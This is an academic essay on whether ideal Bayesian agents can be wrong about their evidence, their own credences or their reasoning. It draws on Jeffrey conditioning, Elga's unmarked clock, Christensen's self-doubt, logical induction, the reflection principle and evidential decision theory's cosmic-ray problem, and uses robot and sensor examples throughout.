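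Here is a simple model. Suppose the background value x has a probability density of exp(−|x|/s)/2s, where a larger s means more uncertainty, and that it is independent of the choice. A gamble with chance p of gaining G then dominates a sure gain of 1 if

p(1 − exp(−G/s)) ≥ 1 − exp(−1/s)

Let s be a million. For the 1% chance of 200, the left side is about two in a million and the right side about one in a million, so the agent must take the gamble, as expected value recommends. But the left side never exceeds p, so if p is below about one in a million, no prize is large enough to make the gamble compulsory. The mugger's offer, measured in happy days, has a p of 10⁻¹⁶, so Pascal is not required to accept it.

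The answer depends heavily on s. If the background uncertainty is as large as 10²⁰ happy days, the left side is about 10⁻¹⁸ and the right side 10⁻²⁰, so Pascal must hand over the wallet. With very little background uncertainty, the rule is too permissive. It would let a robot that cares only about its own errands take either route past the control panel, even if its arm had a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of causing the disaster, because neither route gives it the better chance at every level of value.

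## Can an ideal agent be wrong about what it sees?

A physical agent can misread what it observes, but conditionalisation does not allow for that error once the agent has decided what it saw. Leitgeb and Pettigrew, for example, state the rule for an agent that learns a proposition "with certainty and nothing more".

Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, argues that decision theory works better with a version of conditionalisation that allows the proposition an agent updates on to be false. An agent that conditionalises on a mistaken observation may then be following the rule correctly. But it is still certain of a falsehood, so it will bet any amount that the falsehood is true.

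### An alarm that is probably false

Suppose a robot looks after a tank of poisonous gas. The chance that the tank bursts in any given minute is one in a billion. A sensor always sounds an alarm if the tank bursts, but it also sounds by mistake in one minute out of a million. Now the alarm sounds. If the robot conditionalises on "the tank has burst", its credence in a burst becomes 1. If it conditionalises on "the sensor reads alarm", the result is very different:

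Cr(burst | alarm) ≈ 0.000000001 / (0.000000001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.001

The burst is only about 0.1% likely. The sensor is very reliable, but bursts are so rare that it gives about a thousand false alarms for every real one.

Suppose shutting down the plant loses 10,000 units of utility and ignoring a burst loses a million. The robot should shut down the plant only if its credence in a burst is above 1%. Its credence is still below that, so it should not shut down the plant yet. If it treated every alarm as proof of a burst, it would lose about ten million units to false alarms for every million it saved.

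A second sensor of the same kind would help a great deal. If the two sensors err independently, two alarms raise the credence in a burst to 99.9%. If one false alarm in a hundred comes from a power surge that sets off both sensors, two alarms raise it only to about 9%, which is still enough to justify shutting down. But a robot that was already certain of a burst would have no use for a second sensor. If that sensor stayed silent, the robot would have to conditionalise on an event to which it had given zero probability.

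### How far back can the evidence go?

The robot avoids the mistake by treating the sensor's reading, rather than the state of the tank, as its evidence. But the sensor's signal travels down a wire into the robot's memory, where a bit may flip. If this produces a false "alarm" in one minute out of 100,000, the robot's credence in a burst should be only about 0.009%. So perhaps its evidence should be "my memory contains the word 'alarm'", but the robot could also make an error when it reads its memory.

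Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, describes a similar retreat to more cautious claims. You turn on the radio and seem to learn that it is raining in Singapore. Someone might object that you really learned only that the radio is reporting rain, or that you are having an experience as of such a report. The objector hopes to find propositions that you learn if and only if they are true.

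Schoenfield doubts that even experience provides them. The newsreader might have a British accent and pause before the word "Singapore". Your experience could include both features without your noticing them, and so without your learning that it does. She also points out that small children learn about the world, perhaps before they have any concept of experience. If so, not everything we learn directly is about our own experience.

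The retreat must stop somewhere for conditionalisation to work, because conditionalisation always gives some proposition a credence of 1. Richard Jeffrey, who also developed evidential decision theory, proposed a rule that lets an agent update without becoming certain of any new proposition.

### Learning without certainty

On Jeffrey's view, an experience can change an agent's credence in E to some number q below 1, without making the agent certain of anything. The agent then averages the credences it would have had if it had learned E or learned that E was false:

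Cr_new(H) = q · Cr_old(H | E) + (1 − q) · Cr_old(H | not E)

This is Jeffrey conditioning, and it gives the same result as ordinary conditionalisation when q is 1. If the forager knew that her test strip had stayed white, her credence that the mushroom is a death cap would be 0.027, as before. If she knew that it had turned red, her credence would be 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. But she sees the strip in poor light and becomes only 90% confident that it is white. Her credence should then be 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.094, which is more than three times what it would be if she were certain that the strip was white.

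The formula does not determine what q should be, which causes trouble if she looks twice. If one glance makes her 90% confident that the strip is white and another makes her 60% confident, Jeffrey conditioning gives a final credence of 0.9 or 0.6, depending only on which glance came last. A common remedy is to describe a glance by how many times more likely the strip is to look that way if it is white than if it is red. If this ratio is four, her credence that the strip is white rises from 0.74 to 0.92. A second, independent glance with the same ratio raises it to 0.98, and the order of the glances no longer matters. But to know the ratio, she has to know how white and red strips tend to look in poor light. If she knows that, she could conditionalise on "the strip looks like this", which brings back the question of whether she could be wrong about how it looks.

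Jeffrey's formula also assumes that the experience leaves her credences conditional on E unchanged, and this assumption can fail too. If the strip is white but blotchy, she may suspect that it is too old to react, and a white strip should then reassure her less. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) generalises Jeffrey's rule to cases like this, in which learning that E is true also changes one's view of what made it true.

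Another difficulty arises when the agent suspects that its senses are faulty. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) describes a person who bites into a pear that tastes sour, but who may have taken a drug that makes her judgements of taste worthless. An earlier rule of Gallow's treats the sour taste as evidence if she is drug-free and as no evidence if she is drugged, then averages the two results, weighted by her prior credence in each possibility. He later rejected this rule because it never changes her credence that she is drugged. As in the alarm example, a surprising observation is often better evidence about the observer than about the world. Suppose her prior credence that she is drugged was 1/2, and only one pear in a million is sour. The rule leaves that credence at 1/2 and makes her about 50% confident that the pear is sour. If the drug makes half of all pears taste sour,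 she should instead be more than 99.999% confident that she is drugged.

### The unmarked clock

So far, the agent has at least known what its evidence was. The philosopher Timothy Williamson used a clock with no markings to argue that an agent can't always know this. *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga 2013) discusses a version in which the minute hand moves in jumps of one minute. You glance at the clock when it shows 12:17. Elga supposes that you should be 99% confident that the time is within a minute of 12:17, with about a third of your confidence on each of 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. If the clock had shown 12:18, you should have divided your confidence among 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19. So what you should believe depends on exactly where the hand is, which you can't see.

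Let H be the proposition that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18. If the time is 12:17, your 99% confidence in H is right. If it is 12:16 or 12:18, your confidence should be only about 66%, because one of your three likely times would be outside H. You think it is about twice as likely that the time is 12:16 or 12:18 as that it is 12:17. So you think your confidence in H is probably too high and certainly not too low, yet it seems reasonable to keep it.

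Elga traces the puzzle to a tempting principle, that your credence should be the average of the credences you think might be rational, weighted by how likely each is to be the rational one. Here that average is about 77%. He rejects the principle because a fact about which credence is rational can itself be evidence. If you found out that 66% was the rational credence in H, you could work out that the time was 12:16 or 12:18, and H would then be certain. His replacement takes this into account:

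Cr(H | P is the rational credence function) = P(H | P is the rational credence function)

You should defer to the ideal credences only after adding the information that they are ideal. In the clock case, H is then certain if the time is any of the three likely ones, and your 99% confidence is consistent with the principle.

Elga's principle seems right if the case is possible, but whether it is possible is in dispute. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, argues that ideal agents suffer only from random error, not systematic error, and that Elga's criticism fails because he ignores this. To see why the kind of error might matter, suppose a robot's camera reports a time that is sometimes, at random, a minute too early or too late. The robot can conditionalise on "the camera reports 12:17", so what it should believe depends on the report, which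 it has, and not on the true position of the hand. The puzzle then disappears, but only if the robot can read the camera's report without error.

### When conditionalising is a bad plan

If an agent may be unable to tell what its evidence is, conditionalising on that evidence can be a mistake. In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an influential argument for conditionalisation. They proved that it is the plan for responding to evidence with the highest expected accuracy, which is how close the agent expects its credences to come to the truth if it follows the plan. Schoenfield shows that their proof assumes both that the agent is certain that whatever it learns will be true and that exactly one of the things it might learn is true.

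A game with three cups shows what can happen without the second assumption. A ball is equally likely to be under cup 1, 2 or 3. You guess cup 2, and your opponent Bonnie lifts one of the other cups to show you that it is empty. If both of the other cups are empty, she picks one at random. You will learn either "the ball is not under cup 1" or "the ball is not under cup 3", and both are true if the ball is under cup 2. Conditionalising on either one raises your credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. You can foresee this increase before she lifts a cup, which suggests that something is wrong.

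Schoenfield proves that the best plan in general is to conditionalise on the proposition that you learned P, instead of on P itself. *Accurate Updating* (2025) calls this metaconditionalization. A plan specifies a set of credences for each thing you might learn, and you will use those credences only if you learn it, so the best ones assume that you have learned it. For example, Bonnie always shows you cup 1 if the ball is under cup 3, but only half the time if it is under cup 2. Given that you learned "not cup 1", your credence should be 1/3 in cup 2 and 2/3 in cup 3.

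To compare accuracy, let the penalty for a set of credences be the sum, over the three cups, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for the cup with the ball and 0 for the others. Conditionalising on "not cup 1" always gives a penalty of 1/2. Schoenfield's plan gives 8/9 if the ball is under cup 2 and 2/9 otherwise, so its expected penalty is lower, at 4/9.

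Gallow reports a more alarming result from Bernhard Salow. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and your credence that you are is 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows you an empty cup other than cup 2. If you conditionalise only on the fact that this cup is empty, your credence that you are popular rises to 1/2. Repeating the exercise raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not you are popular.

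Most people could avoid this by conditionalising on "my friend showed me cup 1". The problem arises only if you can learn that cup 1 is empty without learning that you learned it. Salow concludes that this is impossible. Philosophers who think it is possible are called externalists about evidence, and Gallow argues that they should give up conditionalisation instead. He doesn't think they can simply adopt Schoenfield's plan, which requires the agent to be certain of something they may be unable to tell. His own rule allows for the chance that the agent will respond to the wrong piece of evidence. It has the highest expected accuracy among the plans he thinks externalists should regard as available, and it never permits this kind of self-delusion.

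Yoaav Isaacs and Jeffrey Russell also start from the fact that an agent may fail to form the beliefs it plans to have. Someone who plans to be certain of every truth will probably end up certain of some falsehoods. Suppose a robot plans one set of credences for a red light and another for a green one, and mixes them up one time in a hundred. If the colours are equally likely, it should plan to be 99% confident of red when the light is red, because it will sometimes end up with those credences when the light is green. Isaacs and Russell argue that in some cases accuracy does not favour conditionalising on any information at all.

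Meehan and Zhang defend conditionalisation with a different test, which adds up a rule's expected accuracy across all learning situations, including those in which agents can't tell what they have learned. Conditionalisation scores highest among rules that treat a given piece of evidence the same way in every situation. That is a good reason to build it into an agent that will meet evidence of every kind and can't adjust its response to each situation. A robot that knows how its own sensor fails has less reason to use a uniform rule.

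### Deciding without knowing your own credences

Agents can also misread themselves. Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it can know that they are. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, argue that the parts of an agent's decision situation (its credences, utilities and available acts) are not luminous. For example, nobody can reliably tell a credence of 0.523924357 from one of 0.523924358.

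This can make an agent accept bets that it cannot win. Suppose Jane's credence that it will rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She can buy either of two tickets for 25 cents each. Ticket A pays $1 if it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4. Ticket B pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6.

If her credence in rain is in fact 0.6, her credence that ticket A will pay is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so she buys it. But ticket A can pay only if her credence in rain is 0.4, so she is sure to lose. Her credence that ticket B will pay is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so she turns it down. If her credence in rain is 0.4, she makes the opposite mistake, buying B and refusing A. In both cases she loses 25 cents, whether or not it rains.

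Isaacs and Levinstein propose that an agent should maximise expected utility using its credences conditional on its *actual* decision situation, D, whether or not it knows what that situation is:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁ | D) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | D) · U(Oₙ)

They call this kind of theory self-confident. If Jane's credence in rain is 0.6, then conditional on that fact, her credence is 0 that ticket A will pay and 0.4 that ticket B will pay. She should therefore buy B and refuse A, which reverses her earlier choices.

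| Jane's credence in rain | Weather | Standard theory | Self-confident theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Rain | −25¢ | −25¢ |
| 0.6 | Dry | −25¢ | +75¢ |
| 0.4 | Rain | −25¢ | +75¢ |
| 0.4 | Dry | −25¢ | −25¢ |

By her own credence about the weather, she now expects to gain 15 cents in either situation.

Isaacs and Levinstein use the example of a robot called Hal to argue that Jane can follow this advice even though she doesn't know which situation she is in. Hal's builder cannot make him certain of his own credences, but can program how they lead to his acts. Hal will win more bets if the program is self-confident. He needs no beliefs about his credences for this, because the program works directly on the credences.

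The drawback is that such an agent may be unable to understand its own choices. For the chance of a nickel, it would bet its life that its decision situation is exactly what it in fact is, even if it expects to die. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that the standard theory has a similar problem, because it also bases its advice on the agent's actual credences, and an agent that doesn't know them can't always tell what the theory recommends.

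The reply is fair, but Hal's advantage depends on his hardware. If a bit flips in the memory that stores his credence in rain, the corrupted number becomes his actual credence. He will bet everything that he has it, and he will be right, but he may now be badly wrong about the rain. If the circuit that reads the number fails, he can lose that bet, which the theory was meant to make safe.

### Could an ideal agent always know its evidence?

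Internalists, who reject externalism, hold that an agent's evidence always includes the fact that it has exactly that evidence and no more. If they are right, Salow's trick can't work, and conditionalising gives the same result as Schoenfield's plan.

Gallow gives internalists an argument based on introspection. Suppose you look under one of the three cups. You might learn only that the ball is not under cup 1, or only that it is not under cup 2, and both facts could be true at once. Internalists say that a rational agent also notices how its credences have just changed. If you become certain that cup 1 is empty, you also learn that you have become certain of this. The same look can't produce both that change and the corresponding change for cup 2, so your full evidence leaves no doubt about which fact you learned.

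Elga thinks it "seems desperate" to insist that someone looking at the unmarked clock must be certain what it is rational to believe. Schoenfield is more sympathetic to this demand, at least for agents who process information ideally. Such an agent need not know every fact, but it is already supposed to become certain of everything its evidence entails. She argues that becoming certain that it learned P is just one more operation on P. She also shows that anyone who judges rationality by expected accuracy must accept that there is some class of propositions that rational agents are certain of exactly when those propositions are true.

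For a machine, this is a demand on its hardware. If the robot stores each input in one part of its memory and a record of that input in another, the two will always match only if no particle or surge ever changes one without the other. Extra copies could make a mismatch rarer but not impossible, as with majority voting. An internalist can still say that an *ideal* agent has flawless introspection, but then no physical agent is ideal, however well it weighs its evidence.

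A less demanding option is to treat whichever signal starts the robot's updating process as its evidence. The robot would become certain of a label for that signal, similar to the labels that Schwarz gives his robot's motor commands, and the label alone would imply nothing about the tank, the sensor or the wire. Faults in any of these would then affect only how likely the signal is with and without a burst, and the robot could allow for them in advance. It would often be wrong about the tank but never about its evidence. The remaining danger is that the updating process itself goes wrong after the signal arrives, which would be a failure of reasoning rather than perception.

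## Can an ideal agent have reason to doubt its own reasoning?

An agent can plan for a faulty sensor by considering how often such sensors fail. A fault in its own reasoning is harder to plan for, because the agent would have to rely on that same reasoning to do so. Christensen (2007) argues in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that an agent that takes this possibility seriously will break the rules of probability, even if it has never made a mistake.

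### A proof and a cup of coffee

Suppose you prove a theorem of logic, T, and check the proof several times. You are very confident in T, but you have made slips before when balancing your chequebook. Let M be the claim that a mistake in your reasoning has led you to believe T when T is false. Given your past slips, your credence in M should be above zero. M entails that T is false, so your credence that T is false should be at least as high as your credence in M, and your credence in T should be below 1. But T is a logical truth, and the probability axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth.

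Christensen says he would not bet his house against a nickel that such a proof is correct. If the house is worth $500,000, the bet is good only if the chance of a mistake is below one in ten million. An agent whose credence in T is 1 would take the bet at any odds.

You could easily become certain of T, but you would be less rational if you did. This problem differs from the familiar complaint about the probability axioms, which is that nobody can be certain of every logical truth. Doubting a logical truth also affects ordinary beliefs. If P entails Q but you are not quite sure that it does, you will probably be a little more confident of P than of "P and Q", although the two are logically equivalent.

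You can have reason to doubt your proof of T, even though a proof of T is also a proof that you are not mistaken about T. Suppose a trusted colleague tells you that someone has been slipping a drug into people's coffee, including yours. The drug makes 99% of people prone to errors of reasoning, and the other 1% are immune. Those affected feel clear-headed, and the only symptom most of them notice is sweaty palms. Your palms are sweating. It would be absurd to dismiss the warning by pointing to your proof. If affected people get such proofs right only half the time, your credence in T should be about 50%, even if you are in fact immune, because you can't tell that you are.

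If the proof cannot remove this strong doubt, it cannot remove a weak one either, and an agent that knows it can malfunction always has at least a weak doubt.

### Could an ideal agent be sure of itself?

Perhaps only imperfect reasoners should have such doubts. In 1987 Jordan Howard Sobel described "ideal intellects" that are certain of their own coherence. He pointed out that an agent without this certainty can accept a bet it is certain to lose. For example, a coherent agent that is only 99% confident of its coherence will agree to pay a bookmaker $1 if it is coherent and receive $99 if it is not. Since it is coherent, it loses $1.

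Christensen replies that this is not a real Dutch book. The bets in a Dutch book lose money whatever happens, but this agent would win if it were incoherent. The bookmaker profits only by knowing a fact that the agent doesn't, and anyone can lose money that way.

An ideal agent does not know every fact, so it would need evidence that its own reasoning is perfect, and it is hard to see what evidence would be good enough. A spotless record up to noon does not rule out a first mistake one second later. Introspection is no better, since some impairments go unnoticed.

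The agent also cannot establish its reliability from the theorems it has proved. Suppose it is only moderately confident in its ability to recognise theorems, but is still allowed to be certain of each one it accepts. After accepting 10,000 theorems, it could conclude that it had never made a mistake and that its ability was therefore extraordinary. Christensen compares this to testing a car's fuel gauge against its own readings.

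Schwarz sees no problem here for an ideal agent, which doesn't need to prove a theorem to know it. If it works through some proofs and they all reach conclusions it already knew to be true, it has good evidence that its proofs are reliable. This seems right for an agent defined only by what it believes. But a machine that knows a theorem without proving it must still store the theorem somewhere, and the stored bits can flip, so it would have to doubt its memory instead of its proofs.

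An agent with no beliefs about itself would also have no self-doubt. Christensen compares such an agent to someone who is certain it is four o'clock because her watch shows that time, and who has never considered that the watch might be wrong. Her certainty is a failing even if the watch is right.

### Should the agent ignore the warning?

The warning about the coffee is higher-order evidence, which Knoks describes as evidence about our evidence and our capacity to evaluate it. Some philosophers deny that such evidence should always change what we believe.

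In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that it is irrational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. He restricts this claim to requirements that one could work out without observing the world. His argument starts from the widely accepted premise that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Suppose your evidence requires you to believe T, but a misleading warning makes it rational to think that rationality forbids believing T. Then you are irrational if you believe T, because you think it is forbidden, and irrational if you don't, because your evidence requires it. Titelbaum avoids this conflict by denying that the warning could make it rational to think that believing T is forbidden. So if two equally capable people disagree about the same evidence, the one who evaluated it correctly should keep her view. By the same reasoning, a logician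 who is immune to the drug should stay confident in T.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, also doubts that warnings can always override good reasoning. If they can, she argues, a theory of justified belief needs rules on two levels, one for responding to evidence and another for responding to signs that you have responded badly. The rules can then conflict, so that you ought to believe something and also ought to suspend judgement about it. Adding an exception to the first rule would only postpone the conflict, because you might get evidence that you had misapplied the amended rule. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that her main argument fails against some theories on which warnings do override good reasoning.

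If we tell people to ignore the warning when their proof is correct, those with bad proofs will think the advice applies to them. Titelbaum can answer that he is evaluating states of mind, not giving advice. Christensen agrees that the quality of the reasoning matters. If one person reaches a conclusion by flawless reasoning and another by blunders, the first person's confidence is more rational, even if both have the same reasons for self-doubt.

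But a robot's designer needs a rule that the robot can follow when it can't tell whether it is working properly. Suppose a robot gains 1 by acting on a true theorem, loses 10 by acting on a false one, and gets 0 if it does nothing. If a fault like the drug leaves its proofs right only about half the time, a robot that ignores the warning loses about 4.4 per theorem on average, while one that heeds it does nothing and gets 0.

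### Conflicting ideals

Christensen concludes that three ideals of rationality conflict. An agent's credences should respect logic, fit the evidence, and reflect the agent's beliefs about its own reliability. He doubts that any useful model of an agent with limited information can satisfy all three. This leads to his version of Murphy's Law, that if something may have gone wrong in your thinking about a logical truth T, then something has. Either you are certain of T and ignore the chance of a mistake, or you are uncertain of T and violate the probability axioms.

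He still thinks coherence is an ideal. Simplicity remains a virtue in scientific theories even when scientists have to give some of it up for a better fit with the data. Similarly, more coherent credences are better if everything else is equal. He thinks it makes little difference whether we call an agent that strikes the best balance "ideally rational". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* treats it as an open question whether incompatible norms apply in such cases.

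This answer seems the most plausible of the three, but it leaves the agent without a formula for responding to the news about the drug. A coherent agent's credence in T is 1 given any evidence, so conditionalisation can't represent how the news should affect that credence.

Elga counts it against a view if it makes perfect rationality inconsistent. Under his principle, agents should defer to the ideal credences on the assumption that those credences are ideal, and this resolves some cases of self-doubt without a conflict. In one of his examples, ground control tells a pilot, Bill, that his air will probably run low on oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. The air stays normal, but Bill should still doubt that his credences are ideal.

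Suppose Bill is wondering whether a storm will reach the airport. He thinks set A and set B are equally likely to be the ideal credences. Set A gives a probability of 0.8 that the storm will reach the airport, and set B gives 0.4. But each set includes some doubt about whether it is the ideal one. If we assume that A is ideal, A's probability becomes 0.9, and if we assume that B is ideal, B's becomes 0.2. Under Elga's principle, Bill should average 0.9 and 0.2, which gives 0.55, whereas averaging the original figures would give 0.6.

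The principle doesn't help with logic or arithmetic. If every set of credences that might be ideal is coherent, each gives T a probability of 1 on any assumption, so the average is 1 too. Bill can therefore use the principle to allow for his doubts about the storm, but not for the chance that he added up his fuel incorrectly. Christensen later argued in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* that there are good reasons to doubt even this principle.

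### Must a rational agent know all of logic?

Christensen's conflict would disappear if rationality did not require certainty about logical truths. The main argument that it does require this is a Dutch book argument. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth T. It should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if T is true. Since T must be true, the agent is bound to lose 10 cents.

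The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this sets an implausibly high standard, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't in order to offer it a bet it is sure to lose. Unlike Sobel's bet, such a bet loses in every possible case, but an agent that hasn't proved T is no better able to foresee the loss.

The probability axioms require that, if A entails B, you are at least as confident of B as of A. Ian Hacking called for a weaker standard in his 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list him among those who would relax this rule until someone has proved the entailment. An agent could then be unsure of the prime factors of 82,717, or of a remote digit of π, until it has worked them out.

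The requirement can't be dropped altogether, though. Titelbaum points out that it is connected to rules of reasoning that everyone wants to keep. Suppose you are only 90% sure that, if all humans are mortal, the human Socrates is mortal. You could then be up to 10 percentage points more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. So a theory that lets agents doubt every logical truth can't require them to draw even the simplest conclusions. A theory could instead require certainty only about logical truths that are sufficiently obvious to the agent, but someone would have to define "sufficiently obvious".

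### Putting a price on unproved statements

Relaxing the rule doesn't settle how confident an agent should be before it has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for this, called the logical induction criterion. They define it using an imaginary market with a share for every sentence in a formal language. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if false. A reasoner's credence in a sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

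A trader is a program that reads each day's prices and places orders. The criterion covers only efficient traders, whose running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Which winnings and losses count as possible depends on what the theorem prover has proved so far. A reasoner satisfies the criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

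The traditional Dutch book argument sets no limit on how much logic the bookmaker knows. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard that limits the trader betting against the reasoner to what an efficient program can work out. The reasoner fails only if such a trader can keep making money from it, so it can make some mistakes and still pass. They prove that a computer program can meet this standard.

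A reasoner that meets the criterion must settle on a price for each sentence. If the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, making 20 cents each time with no limit on its total profit. The full proof, in *Logical Induction* (2016), also limits how much debt the trader can run up along the way.

If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" should approach 10 cents as n grows. The reasoner can also trust sentences long before it can prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the rest. In the limit, the prices obey the probability axioms, and only provable sentences get a price of $1. The reasoner therefore approaches logical omniscience but need not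 reach it on any particular day.

The guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit their reasoner may take a very long time to reach good prices and uses its resources inefficiently. The criterion also doesn't remove Christensen's worry, because it allows for a reasoner that has not yet proved T but assumes the theorem prover's list is correct. The logician who drank the coffee has reason to think her own list of proved sentences contains mistakes.

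These reasoners also trust their future selves, which makes sense only if their later thinking is sound. Roughly, if one of them learns that it will later have a credence above 0.8 in some sentence, it should now have a credence of at least about 0.8 in that sentence.

### Expecting your beliefs to be corrupted

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for ordinary credences, called the reflection principle:

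Cr(A | Cr_later(A) = r) = r

If you learned that you would later be 70% confident of rain tomorrow, you should be 70% confident of it now. This is reasonable if your later self will have all your present evidence and more, and will respond to it correctly.

Now suppose the robot that looks after the gas tank knows that it might become certain tomorrow that the tank has burst, and that a fault is a thousand times more likely to cause this than a real burst. If the robot learned today that it would be certain tomorrow, its credence in a burst should be only about 0.1%, as it was after the single alarm. But the reflection principle would require it to be certain today.

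The principle can fail without any unusual fault. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, discusses W. J. Talbott's example of someone who knows what she ate for breakfast today but expects to have forgotten in a year. Expecting to be less confident later gives her no reason to doubt her memory now.

An agent that violates the principle is open to a Dutch strategy, a series of bets spread over time that guarantees a loss. Suppose a robot is 10% confident that it will rain tomorrow, and it knows that a power surge tonight will raise its confidence to 50%, whether or not it is going to rain. A bookmaker who also knows this pays the robot 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. After the surge, he sells the ticket back for 50 cents, so the robot loses 40 cents whether or not it rains.

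The strategy works even if the surge has only a 1% chance. The bookmaker makes the ticket sale conditional on the surge and adds a bet that pays the robot 19.8 cents if the surge comes and costs it 0.2 cents if it doesn't. The robot considers both deals fair, but it loses 20.2 cents if there is a surge and 0.2 cents if there isn't.

Miller reports a 1991 argument by Christensen that this doesn't make the robot irrational before the surge. Suppose a husband is 10% confident of rain and his wife is 50% confident. If they share a bank account, a bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from him for 10 cents and sell it to her for 50. Together they are sure to lose 40 cents, but this doesn't show that either is irrational. The robot before the surge and the robot after it are in the same position as the couple. The robot could prevent the loss by obeying the reflection principle, but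 it would then have to adopt the corrupted credence early. It would do better to lock its account before the surge.

A common repair is to apply the principle only to agents that are certain they will update correctly on true evidence, but no physical agent should be certain of that. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, offers a version that allows for lost information. If you trust your later self's judgement completely, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your current evidence. This handles the forgotten breakfast but not the surge, because the robot has no reason to trust its judgement after a surge. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, supplements van Fraassen's principle with a backward-looking one for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

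### Unreliable generals

Miller compares an agent with fallible reasoning to a computer network with faulty parts. He uses a problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982. Several Byzantine generals besieging a city must agree whether to attack or retreat. Some may be traitors, who can send different messages to different colleagues. The majority votes described earlier relied on one voter to collect every answer, but the generals have no neutral person to count their votes.

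If one of three generals is a traitor, a loyal general may hear "attack" from one colleague while the other says the first told him to retreat. The loyal general can't tell which of them is lying. Coping with t traitors requires at least 3t + 1 generals, so one traitor requires four. Fewer are enough if the generals can sign their messages in a way that exposes forgeries.

A faulty processor can cause the same trouble by reporting different values to different parts of a machine. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, and it becomes a Byzantine failure if it prevents the parts from reaching the agreement they need. Miller applies this to two friends who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals. They know at least one of them has made a mistake, but they can't reliably find out who without a third person or some other check. One person who adds up the bill twice and gets two different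 totals has the same problem. Miller treats the earlier and later stages of a single agent as separate processors, so the robot that expects a surge has a part it can't trust and too few other parts to outvote it.

Miller argues that uncorrected faults expose an agent to ordinary Dutch books as well as Dutch strategies. For example, an arithmetical error can change an agent's credence in P without changing its credence in "P and Q", and a bookmaker can exploit the mismatch. Christensen had held that an ideal agent must avoid Dutch books but need not avoid every Dutch strategy. Miller thinks this distinction has no principled basis, because both vulnerabilities have the same source.

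He concludes that an agent with a Byzantine failure can't count as ideally rational. An agent without one can meet a very strict ideal that includes the reflection principle. This ideal is not a norm for humans, because they can't avoid such faults.

Miller's conclusion depends on whether a fault has occurred, but Christensen's problem can arise without one. The logician who is immune to the drug has no fault in her reasoning, yet she has as much reason to doubt T as everyone else who drank the coffee. Miller's advice for humans fits her case better. He thinks people should recognise when they have too few independent checks and refuse to bet when they suspect something is impairing their reasoning.

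## What should an agent think of an action it would take only through a malfunction?

An agent that knows itself well can often predict its choices, so it may be certain, or almost certain, that it will never take some of the actions open to it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has trouble assigning a value to such actions. A small chance of malfunction lets EDT assign them a value, but that value may be wrong.

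### Actions with zero probability

EDT can't evaluate an act that the agent is certain it won't do, because that would mean dividing by zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent whose description of itself and its surroundings is accurate enough that the agent gives a probability of zero to every action except the one it will take. It therefore can't use EDT to tell whether another action would be better.

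One way to avoid dividing by zero is to leave out actions to which the agent assigns probability zero. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states EDT with this proviso and illustrates the result with Eve, who can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill and is certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $1 is then the only action she considers, so she takes it.

Physical error seems to solve this problem. No physical agent should be certain of what it will do, whether or not rationality requires regularity in general. Eve should allow for the chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her take the $100. That action then has a positive probability, so EDT can give it a value. Jeffrey's test of ratifiability relied on small chances of error for the same reason.

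### The cosmic-ray problem

Soares and Fallenstein think this doesn't help much. They describe an agent that will almost certainly take a worse action and take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it does take the best action, its hardware is damaged, and it would pay a significant sum for a reset. EDT counts that cost against the best action and may therefore recommend the worse one.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, Eve chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, so taking the $100 is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900 dollars, and she takes the $1. Her fear of this loss is also accurate, because on the rare occasions when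 she does take the $100, she loses $900 overall.

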